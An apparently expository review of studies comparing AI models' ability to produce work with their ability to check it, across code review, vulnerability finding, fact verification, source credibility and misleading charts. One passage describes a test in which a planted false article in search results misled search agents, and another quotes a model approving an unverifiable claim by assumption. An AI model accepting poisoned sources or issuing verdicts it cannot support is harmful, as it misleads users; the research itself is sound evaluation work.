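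The study also suggests that knowing the answer doesn't make a model a better checker. To test Opus's memory, Shen and colleagues gave it only the bug reports and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the reports, presumably because it had seen many of these fixes in training. When reviewing at high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could reproduce completely, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it could reproduce only partly. It may have accepted patches that resembled the remembered fix without checking the details. However, the bugs in the first group may also have been harder to review, and some would have moved to the other group if the memory test had been run again.

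### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Security work also involves both writing code and reviewing it. Exploiting a known flaw means building something that works, while finding a flaw means scrutinizing software that someone else wrote. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software.

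Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. No comparable benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so the evidence for that skill came from real-world use. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But the programme that provided Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

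The software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too, which left its practical advantage unclear.

Its clearer advantages were in judging how serious a flaw was and in raising fewer false alarms, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's skill at exploiting flaws. A model that can demonstrate a flaw in a running program can confirm that the flaw is real before reporting it. Skill at producing work can improve scrutiny in this way, though it helps more with confirming a suspected flaw than with suspecting one in the first place.

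## Recalling facts and verifying claims

Running a program can expose a bug, but most factual claims can't be tested this way. Suppose an article states that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a clinical trial. "Fact checking" this claim could mean any of three tasks. Recognition is judging from memory whether the claim is true. Document comparison is reading the trial report and judging whether it supports the claim. Source judgement is deciding whether to believe the report, given who ran the trial, who paid for it and what other trials found.

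Checking a claim against its source can give a different verdict from checking whether it is true. An article may accurately describe a fraudulent trial, or state a true fact but cite a paper that never mentions it. A document or chart may also contradict what the checker remembers.

Models that recall more facts are also better at telling true statements from false ones, so task competence predicts this skill well. It only loosely predicts how well models compare documents. There is little sign that it helps them judge sources, and models that are good at finding answers can be very easy to mislead.

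### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap, meaning a difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A computational gap arises when finding an answer takes a long search but checking it does not, as with factorisation. An aesthetic gap arises when a model prefers better writing than it can produce. A factual gap arises when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but gives the wrong answer when asked to name the capital. Confirming takes only a yes or no, but to name the capital the model must produce the right words from its whole vocabulary.

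Researchers can trace a factual gap to particular training sentences, which is much harder to do for reasoning or taste. To control those sentences, the team invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as politics and medicine. One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The team then trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. There were two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3–4 billion parameters and one with 11–14 billion.

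The training had three phases. In the acquisition phase, the team trained the models on the invented facts. The other two phases each started from models that had learned those facts. In the continual learning phase, the team trained them on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. In the updating phase, the team replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The training sentences never included the test questions, which asked the models either to name an answer or to say whether a given answer was correct.

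In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. At some points in training, a model verified well above chance while recalling almost nothing. More training usually closed the gap, although the small Phi-4 model never closed it completely. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, as recall collapsed while verification accuracy declined slowly and levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models.

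Davidson and colleagues found that after an update, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when the team asked about each answer separately, the models confirmed both. The team calls this a "multi-verse" state.

Two thresholds can explain all of these results. Suppose training gives each possible answer a strength between 0 and 1. The model confirms any answer with a strength above 0.3, but it names an answer only if that answer is the strongest and exceeds 0.7.

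- As the strength of Hoibalbali rises, it passes 0.3 before it passes 0.7, so the model can confirm the cure before it can name it.
- If unrelated training lowers the strength from 0.9 to 0.5, the model can no longer name the cure but still confirms it.
- If an update gives a new cure a strength of 0.9 and leaves Hoibalbali at 0.5, the model names the new cure and confirms both.

A model has to choose between answers when it must name one, but a yes-or-no question involves only one answer at a time. None of the rewritten sentences stated that Hoibalbali was no longer the cure, so the training didn't teach the models to reject it. Many real updates also leave out the fact they replace. For example, a report of a new world record often doesn't mention the old one.

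The experiment may make verification look somewhat easier than it is. To test whether models would reject wrong answers, the team paired Hoibalbali with a real disease such as malaria, because a question about two unrelated invented names has no clear answer. A model could reject that pairing without having learned which invented disease the drug cures.

### What GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 recognise

The team could not control what commercial models were trained on, so it chose facts that the media cover to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The false statements were close to the truth, changing the index by up to 2%, a score by up to 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

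The table averages results over the three kinds of fact, with the models at low reasoning effort. The last column is (1 + c)/2, the latent-solver formula for free text, with c set to the share of facts recalled.

| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
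| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

The six models rank in the same order by recall, balanced accuracy and detection rate. The sample is small, and models from one developer share much of their training. GPT-5.4 nano also scored zero partly because it declined to answer most recall questions about the less widely covered facts. Even so, these rankings agree more closely than those in the earlier comparisons of writing and checking proofs.

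Five of the six balanced accuracies are within two points of the formula's prediction, but the models do not behave like latent solvers. A latent solver with GPT-5.4's recall would accept only 45% of the true statements and reject nearly all the false ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of the true statements and rejected only 64% of the false ones. It gained accuracy by recognising facts it couldn't recall, but lost about as much by accepting false statements.

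GPT-5.4's raw scores of 45% on recall and 73% on verification exaggerate the difference between the two skills, because guessing scores 50% on the yes-or-no verification questions and almost nothing on the recall questions. On a scale where guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, its verification score is 46%, about the same as its recall score.

Recognition has a clearer advantage over recall for facts with moderate coverage. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled half of the scores. When asked to verify scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept only the correct score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the false one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2%, assuming its two verdicts are independent. In the rest, it would accept both scores or neither.

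As in code review, false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If one statement in ten were false and GPT-5.4 performed at its average rates, about 72% of the statements it rejected would be true.

Longer reasoning did not improve recall, and it made the GPT-5.4 models more lenient. Raising the effort setting from low to medium increased the share of true statements that GPT-5.4 mini accepted from 71% to 91%, but lowered its detection rate from 54% to 43%.

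No model declined to verify a statement, even though several had declined to recall facts of the same kind. A model can give a verdict without knowing the answer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning about an August 2002 lottery draw shows. It wrote that it could not look up the numbers, that statements in such prompts often match their source data, and that it would therefore treat this one as correct. Because these tests asked for a verdict, they don't show whether a model would object to a false claim without being asked.

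To test whether models accept outdated facts, the team used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Each false statement gave the wrong song for a particular rank and week. Models rejected these statements less often when the song had held that rank in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away and had faded by five weeks.

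This resembles the multi-verse state, but it could also be confusion about dates. GPT-5.4 was more prone to accept songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if the model retained old facts. Gemini 3 Flash accepted songs from later weeks about as readily as songs from earlier ones, although the later songs were not yet facts in the week in question.

Asking a second model helps only partly, because models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement about the share index in 3.0% of cases, 3.3 times as often as expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of this overlap probably arises because both models know less about older dates, not because they share misconceptions.

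### Comparing a claim with a document

In the study by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, cheap and expensive checkers did about equally well once they could read the source documents. If task competence had a strong effect, the difference between them should have been larger.

This comparison is harder to make for research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. The relevant passage may be anywhere in a long record. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates the citations of 14 models by whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. The models had the most trouble with factual support, and they also differed most on it.

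In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can catch failures in such work. They took search records and reports by strong agents and had a language model plant one error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. This gave 472 pairs, of which 140 had an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

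Many of the errors are small and plausible. In a report on investment models, the editing model swapped the citation numbers 6 and 7, so each claim pointed to the other's source. In a report on enriching crops with selenium, it changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. In an agent's plan for answering a tax question, it added a made-up Congressional Budget Office finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal tax rate.

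Each checker scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50% does not mean that a checker did worse than guessing. A checker that gave both versions of every pair the same score would have a success rate of 0%.

| Checker | Reasoning errors caught | Tool-use errors caught | Report errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
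| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

The best scores among all 14 checkers were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Llama 3.1 70B never scored the original higher in the 140 reasoning pairs. Random variation alone would have produced some successes, so the model must have given both items the same score in nearly every pair. Ties probably lowered the other models' scores too, as they did in the comparison of customer-service judges by Chang, Mao and Qi.

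The least capable models were the worst at catching errors, but among the stronger models, general ability did not predict which did better. The open model GPT-OSS-120B caught more than twice as many reasoning errors as Claude Opus 4.7, but only about half as many tool-use errors. On reports, GPT-5-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for coding agents, had the best scores on both tool use and reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to work with tools may help them judge such work, but they did not test this with a controlled comparison.

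The checkers often missed the errors that matter most for fact checking. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where an agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of the cases where an agent made a claim that was not supported by the source it cited or by anything else it had retrieved. No checker caught more than 52% of these claims. The best checker caught 38% of the cases where an agent invented evidence or left out relevant evidence in its reasoning.

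Some misses are excusable. One planted error changes "admits" to "admit", and a checker that scores a whole report from 1 to 5 could reasonably give both versions the same mark. Swapped citation numbers are more serious, but a reader who doesn't know the sources cannot detect them from the report alone.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the error. When Wang and colleagues had checkers score only the affected step, GPT-5.4 caught 55.7% of the reasoning errors, up from 37.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.4%, up from 24.1%. In practice, a checker isn't told which step contains the error. It could check every step in turn, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms that would raise.

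### Deciding which source to believe

A model that compares claims with a source perfectly will still approve a claim that accurately repeats a bad source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models choose between sources. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same person, building or event, which was invented so that the models could not check the facts from memory. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability that a model would choose each answer.

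The models generally preferred tables from government agencies to those from newspapers, and tables from newspapers to those from private individuals and social media accounts. This is a sensible default, although neither of the tables being compared was correct. But when the social media account's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. Repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence.

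Another comparison shows that the models were responding to seeing the table twice, not to the number of sources. Two accounts contradicted one agency in both cases, but the models' preference shifted by about 34 points when each account supplied a copy of the table and by only 6 points when one table listed both accounts as its sources. In the second case, the models still preferred the government.

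This happened at every model size, but the models had to answer without reasoning first, and models that can reason at length might do better. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

A model may also rate sources sensibly without giving the more reliable ones more weight when it answers a question. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced human ratings of source reliability moderately well. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

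In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested stronger models that could search and reason. They created four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer without searching. In half of the runs, a detailed but false article appeared at the top of the first search results. Other articles contained the truth, usually on several independent sites. Agents had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

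The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. The agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

Without the false article, GPT-5 could usually find the relevant pages and combine them into a correct answer, but that skill did not lead it to question false pages. The test was deliberately hard, since each false article contradicted the answer to its question and supported its claims with made-up studies, statistics or quotes. All six models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

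### Skilled readers who misjudged websites

People can also read well but judge sources badly. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 25 Stanford undergraduates and 10 professional fact checkers evaluate websites. Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that the researchers had assumed all three groups would be proficient.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on two websites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that had broken away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In a second task, they evaluated a website about the minimum wage run by a research institute. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels was behind the institute.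 The third task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure.

| Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's website (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's website (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging the minimum-wage website (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding and confirming the lawsuit's funder (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
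| Average time to find the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Sixty per cent of the students thought the breakaway group's website was the more reliable of the two, and half of the historians did not clearly choose either. The historians had read the page attentively, and seven of them commented on its references. But the group itself had supplied the references, the abstract and the official-looking logo.

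The fact checkers left the page after about half a minute on average to look up the organisation elsewhere, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One spent eight seconds on the College's website before searching for the group's name. When he returned to the article, he recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as an argument against protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

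Lateral reading also takes some skill at searching. One historian searched for the minimum-wage website by name, but the results all came from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to assessing the website's own research pages.

The results show that strong reading skills are not enough for judging sources without a habit of checking other sources. They do not show that reading ability is useless for this, since all the participants read far better than average, and such a narrow range hides much of what the ability contributes. The groups were also small, and fact checkers do this work every day. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact checkers did.

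People can learn this habit. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites earlier projects in which school and college students got better at evaluating websites after teachers showed them fact checkers' strategies. Recognising errors from memory depends more directly on knowledge. Wineburg and McGrew mention a study in which people who knew more about cars were better at spotting errors in Wikipedia.

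The lawsuit task shows how a benchmark could miss the difference between finding an answer and judging its source. The students found the funder fastest, but often on partisan websites. One student took the name from a website that a teachers' union had created to oppose the lawsuit, without confirming it elsewhere. A test of speed alone would have ranked the fact checkers last, because they studied the search results before opening any and then confirmed the name in a second source.

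Tests of AI search tools can have the same flaw if they score only the final answer. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead scored the web pages behind the answers. It rated 3,996 sources from eight language models, Google Search and three AI search tools on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity and authority.

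## Reading charts and detecting misleading ones

A chart can mislead even when all its numbers are right. If a bar chart compares sales of 100 and 110 units on an axis that starts at 95, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although the real difference is 10%. Someone who looks up both values on the axis has read the chart correctly, but scrutiny also requires noticing that the bars exaggerate the difference. Charts are well suited to studying transfer between these skills because researchers can draw the same data fairly and unfairly and ask the same question about both versions.

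### Two tests for people

Researchers usually measure chart reading with the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of well-drawn chart. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (Cui, Ge and colleagues) reproduces one question, in which a pie chart shows the market shares of smartphone makers and the test taker has to decide whether Apple's share is larger than Huawei's. Answering it only requires finding two slices and comparing them. The 191 people in the original study answered 65.5% of the questions correctly on average.

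Ge, Cui and Kay (2023) introduced *CALVI*, a test of critical thinking about charts. It has 45 "trick" questions, each about a chart with a misleader, which they define as a choice in making a chart that can lead to conclusions the data do not support. In one question, a line chart shows GDP per capita in "country Z", and the test taker must decide whether it grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. The labels on the vertical axis are evenly spaced but run 10K, 20K, 30K, 31K, 32K, 33K, 35K, 37K, 40K, so the line makes the later growth look faster. GDP per capita actually rose by about $20,000 in the first period and only about $6,000 in the second.

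Ge and colleagues asked each of 497 people 15 questions about misleading charts, mixed with 15 about ordinary charts so that people could not assume every chart was misleading. People averaged 80% on the ordinary charts and 39% on the misleading ones. Given the spread of the scores, only about 2% of people would do better on the misleading charts than on the ordinary ones, even if the two abilities were unrelated.

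So being able to read ordinary charts is not enough to handle misleading ones. But these averages do not show whether the best readers of ordinary charts are also the best at handling misleading ones. If everyone scored exactly 41 points lower on the trick questions, the two abilities would be perfectly correlated, and the averages would be the same as those observed. Testing the correlation would require comparing each person's scores on the two kinds of question.

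### An early comparison of models

Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, gave VLAT and CALVI to four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best VLAT score, 67.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best CALVI score, 30.0%. The gap between these scores is not strong evidence against transfer, because they belong to different models and the tests do not share a scale.

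People also find CALVI harder. A model that matched the average person on both tests would score 26.5 points lower on CALVI than on VLAT. It is more informative to measure how far each model is from the human average, in standard deviations of the human scores:

| Test taker | VLAT | Distance from human average | CALVI trick questions | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.5% | 0 | 39.0% | 0 |
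| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | +0.2 | 21.8% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | −1.2 | 28.2% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 43.8% | −1.6 | 24.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | −1.7 | 30.0% | −0.6 |

By this measure, three of the four models trailed people by more on ordinary charts than on misleading ones. Only Claude shows the pattern the headline figures suggest. The adjustment is rough because each person answered a random 15 of the 45 trick questions, while the models answered all of them.

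The model that read charts best scored lowest on CALVI, and the one that read them worst scored highest. But with only four models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, a third of the time. The models' CALVI scores are also close to what guessing would achieve on questions with three or four options, so their order is probably mostly chance.

The differences between models and people were much clearer for individual misleaders. Three of the models correctly answered every question about missing normalization, such as a map of total cases that ignores population, while people got about 10% right. On charts with unconventional scale directions, such as an upside-down axis, people were right about half the time and the models 8–18% of the time.

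### Listing a chart's faults

By 2026, the best models read ordinary charts better than the average person. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on a version of the VLAT with new charts and questions, so that the models could not rely on memory. They asked each question 120 times, with the answer options in different orders. All three models scored well above the 65.5% that people averaged on the original test.

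The scrutiny test used 2,855 charts from a benchmark of misleading charts, each labelled with one misleader, and 285 corrected charts, made for the test by removing the misleader from the code that drew them. The prompt named and defined the possible misleaders and asked the model to list all that applied, or to return an empty list. A reader with no reason to suspect a chart gets much less help than this.

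| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified VLAT, basic prompt | 79.9% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Modified VLAT, with a worked example | 57.3% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Modified VLAT, with an example and its reasoning | 56.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Wrong misleaders named, 2,855 misleading charts | 2,291 | 4,364 | 5,191 |
| Wrong misleaders named, 285 corrected charts | 250 | 418 | 625 |

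None of the models was good at naming misleaders. Seto and colleagues sorted the charts into 57 combinations of misleader and chart type and found none that all three models handled well. All three typically failed to name the misleader in seven combinations, including cherry-picked data in line charts.

Some of these failures are excusable. Cherry-picking may be impossible to detect from a line chart alone, because the chart doesn't show which data its maker left out. Seto and colleagues dropped two other misleaders, missing data and concealed uncertainty, because those charts did not look misleading without the questions that came with them. They also had no human scores for this task, so it is unclear how well a careful person would have done.

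The false reports are harder to excuse. On average, Gemini named 2.2 misleaders per corrected chart, GPT-5.2 named 1.5 and Claude named 0.9. Each model named about as many wrong misleaders per misleading chart. Seto and colleagues counted misleaders rather than flagged charts, so these averages are not false alarm rates. Some of the reports are also matters of opinion. The most common report across the three models was that the chart was too small, and the benchmark sets no clear size limit.

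### Did the weakest reader really do best?

Claude had the lowest reading score but was the best at naming misleaders. Seto and colleagues had expected the opposite. There are three reasons to doubt the result's apparent implication that the two skills are separate or even opposed.

First, the sample is only three models. If reading and naming were unrelated, the worst reader would still be the best at naming a third of the time. The other two models also ranked in the same order on both tasks, with Gemini somewhat ahead of GPT-5.2.

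Second, Claude's reading score is probably too low. The prompt asked for a single letter, but Claude tended to discuss every option, and the marking script often counted such replies as wrong even when they reached the right answer. On one question about reading a value from a line chart, Claude scored 100% with the basic prompt and 0% after the team added a worked example. Guessing would have scored 25%, so worse chart reading evidently doesn't fully explain the drop. The marking problem affected the basic prompt too, since Claude scored 0% with it on a stacked bar chart question that GPT-5.2 answered correctly 95% of the time.

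*Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using another language model to pick out the chosen letter from each reply. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9% on the original VLAT and 88.5% on a version with random data that models could not have memorised. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 66.2%. Seto and colleagues tested different models, but these results make it doubtful that Claude Opus 4.5 was really a much weaker reader than the other two.

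Third, the naming score favours short lists. Seto and colleagues measured overlap:

overlap = misleaders in both the model's list and the correct list ÷ misleaders in either list.

Each misleading chart has one correct misleader. A model that names it along with two wrong ones scores 1/3, and a model that leaves it out scores 0. A model that always gave the first kind of answer would average 0.33, while one that named a single misleader and was right half the time would average 0.50, despite catching half as many misleaders.

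Something like this may have happened here. Gemini named an average of 1.8 wrong misleaders per misleading chart, and Claude named 0.8. If all of Gemini's lists had been of average length, it could not have scored above about 0.36, even with the right misleader in every list. Claude named only the right misleader on at least half of the charts in 21 of the 57 combinations, compared with 2 for Gemini. But Claude left out the right misleader on at least half of the charts in 20 combinations, compared with 10 for Gemini.

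By that last measure, the best chart reader was also the least likely to miss the misleading feature. Claude was more selective, which matters because a reviewer that reports two nonexistent faults in every sound chart is of little use. As in code review, a single score mixes how readily a checker objects with how well it tells good work from bad.

### An upside-down axis

Even a fair score for naming misleaders would not show whether a misleader changed how the model read the data. A model may describe the fault correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the chart, or read the data correctly without mentioning the fault.

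An inverted axis makes the difference easy to see. Ge and colleagues give a real example, a 2014 chart of gun deaths in Florida whose vertical axis put low values at the top. Deaths seemed to fall sharply after the state passed its "Stand Your Ground" law in 2005, but they had risen.

Suppose a quantity rises from 30 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. On an ordinary chart, the line rises from 30% of the chart's height to 70%. If the axis is inverted, with 0 at the top, the line falls from 70% of the height to 30%. A reader who goes by the slope sees a fall of 40 points, while one who checks the axis labels at both ends of the line sees a rise from 30 to 70.

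*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark called VisDeception, which has 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight kinds of misleader. The two charts in a pair show the same data but differ in one design choice, such as an inverted axis, a shortened axis, a 3D pie or a confusing colour scale. A model gets the same question about each chart and chooses from seven ordered answers, ranging for example from a strong decrease to a strong increase. The correct answer comes from the data table, so it is the same for both charts.

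A model's error is the number of steps between its answer and the correct one. The Deception Score is the average of

error on the misleading chart − error on the fair chart.

In one pair, the correct answer was option 6, a moderate increase. When the axis was inverted, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose option 2, a moderate decrease, for an error of 4. If a model made that error but answered the fair version correctly, the pair would add 4 − 0 = 4 to the total. If it chose option 2 for both charts, the pair would add 4 − 4 = 0, because the error was the same whether or not the chart was misleading.

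The table shows scores for six of the ten models that Mahbub and colleagues tested. The last column gives scores when the model extracted the chart's data before answering.

| Model | All misleaders | Inverted axes only | All misleaders, data extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
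| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.37 |

Inverted axes misled the models by far the most. They account for about half of GPT-4o's overall score and two thirds of Claude Haiku's. Without them, Claude Haiku's average would be 0.17. Distorted aspect ratios and 3D pies had little effect on most models, so the overall score depends heavily on which misleaders a benchmark includes. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

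The Deception Score is hard to interpret when a model reads charts poorly, because a misleader can only add to a model's errors if the model was getting something right without it. Qwen3-VL-2B scored exactly zero on shortened axes and on charts with two vertical axes. A model that read both versions of each chart perfectly would score zero, but so would one that gave every chart the same answer. Weak reading may partly explain why the 2-billion-parameter model had a lower overall score than the 8-billion (0.64) and 32-billion (0.62) models in the same family.

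### Writing down the data first

Mahbub and colleagues tested a two-stage remedy. First, the model turns the chart into a structured description that lists the chart's data values, the range and properties of its axes, and whether it is drawn in two or three dimensions. The model then answers the question using both the original picture and this description. The researchers did not tell the model at either stage that the chart may be misleading.

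In the inverted-axis example, the description would contain the values 30 and 70 but not the downward slope, so a model could tell whether the quantity rose by comparing the two numbers. Extracting the data reduced the Deception Score of eight of the ten models. On inverted axes, it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 2.11 to 0.95 and GPT-4o's from 1.97 to 1.35.

These results suggest that many of the errors occurred because the models answered from the overall shape of the chart, even though they could read the values. If they had been unable to read the axis, the table would have been wrong too and would not have helped. If this explanation is right, better reading can improve scrutiny, but only when something makes the model apply it to the part of the chart that matters.

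That explanation is incomplete. More than two thirds of GPT-4o's extra error on inverted axes remained even when it had the table. Mahbub and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 misleading charts and found two ways the remedy can fail. Sometimes Flash extracted a wrong value, such as Russia's in a chart with a shortened axis, and then reasoned from it. In other cases, Flash correctly described the axis as inverted but still answered from the slope.

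The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the table. The description had an optional field for "visual warnings", which may have prompted the models to look for problems, and two stages give a model more opportunity to reason than one. The Deception Score can also fall because a model gets worse at reading the fair charts, so a lower score alone does not prove that answers about the misleading charts improved.

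Extracting a chart's data can correct only errors in how the chart presents them. If the Florida chart had been drawn properly but its caption concluded that the law caused the rise in gun deaths, a table of its data would confirm that deaths rose. The caption's reasoning would still be unsound, because other causes could explain the rise. CALVI does not test this kind of error. Ge and colleagues left out unjustified causal claims because judging them requires knowledge of the subject as well as of charts.

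### When a chart contradicts known facts

Knowing the subject can also lead a model to misread a chart. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a bubble chart of the planets in which Mars and Jupiter have swapped sizes. A model that answers from memory will say Jupiter has the larger diameter, even though the chart shows Mars as larger. The team wrote 48 questions about charts that contradict well-known facts and tested 15 models on them.

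A model that answers Jupiter may have misread the chart, or it may have read the chart correctly but answered from prior knowledge. To distinguish these cases, Lee and colleagues also asked the questions with neutral labels instead of names, so the answer could come only from the chart. The table shows seven of the models. The remaining answers matched neither the chart nor the real-world facts, or were inconclusive.

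| Model | Correct with neutral labels | Followed the chart | Followed known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36% | 17% | 58% |

Qwen3-VL-32B could read 73% of the charts when they had neutral labels, but its answers followed only 38% of them when the real names were restored. It must therefore have given answers that contradicted many charts it could read. All 30 people who took the same test tended to follow the chart.

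Lee and colleagues combine the results into an index that runs from −1 for a model that always follows its memory to +1 for one that always follows the chart. The index adjusts for how well each model reads the charts and how many of the facts it knows. Across the 15 models, its rank correlation with the reading score on neutral labels is 0.80 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 0.9). Models that read charts better generally gave the chart more weight, and not only because they misread it less often. This sample is larger and more consistent than the three models behind the apparent reversal.

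Knowledge of the facts explains less. Without a chart, three Qwen3-VL models of different sizes got almost exactly the same share of the facts right, about 63%. Yet the smallest showed almost no preference between chart and memory, while the two larger ones clearly favoured memory.

A checker needs to do more than follow the chart. As with documents, a caption can match a false chart, and a checker of the chart itself should notice that Mars is not larger than Jupiter. The most useful answer would be that the chart shows Mars as larger and that this is false, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow it. A model that chose Mars may therefore have noticed the error or missed it.

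Telling models to trust the chart moved Qwen3-VL-32B's index from −0.50 to +0.60 but did not significantly change GPT-5.5's. On one question, about whether IBM's quarterly revenue was larger than Facebook's, GPT-5.5 followed the chart 97% of the time without that instruction but only 29% of the time with it.

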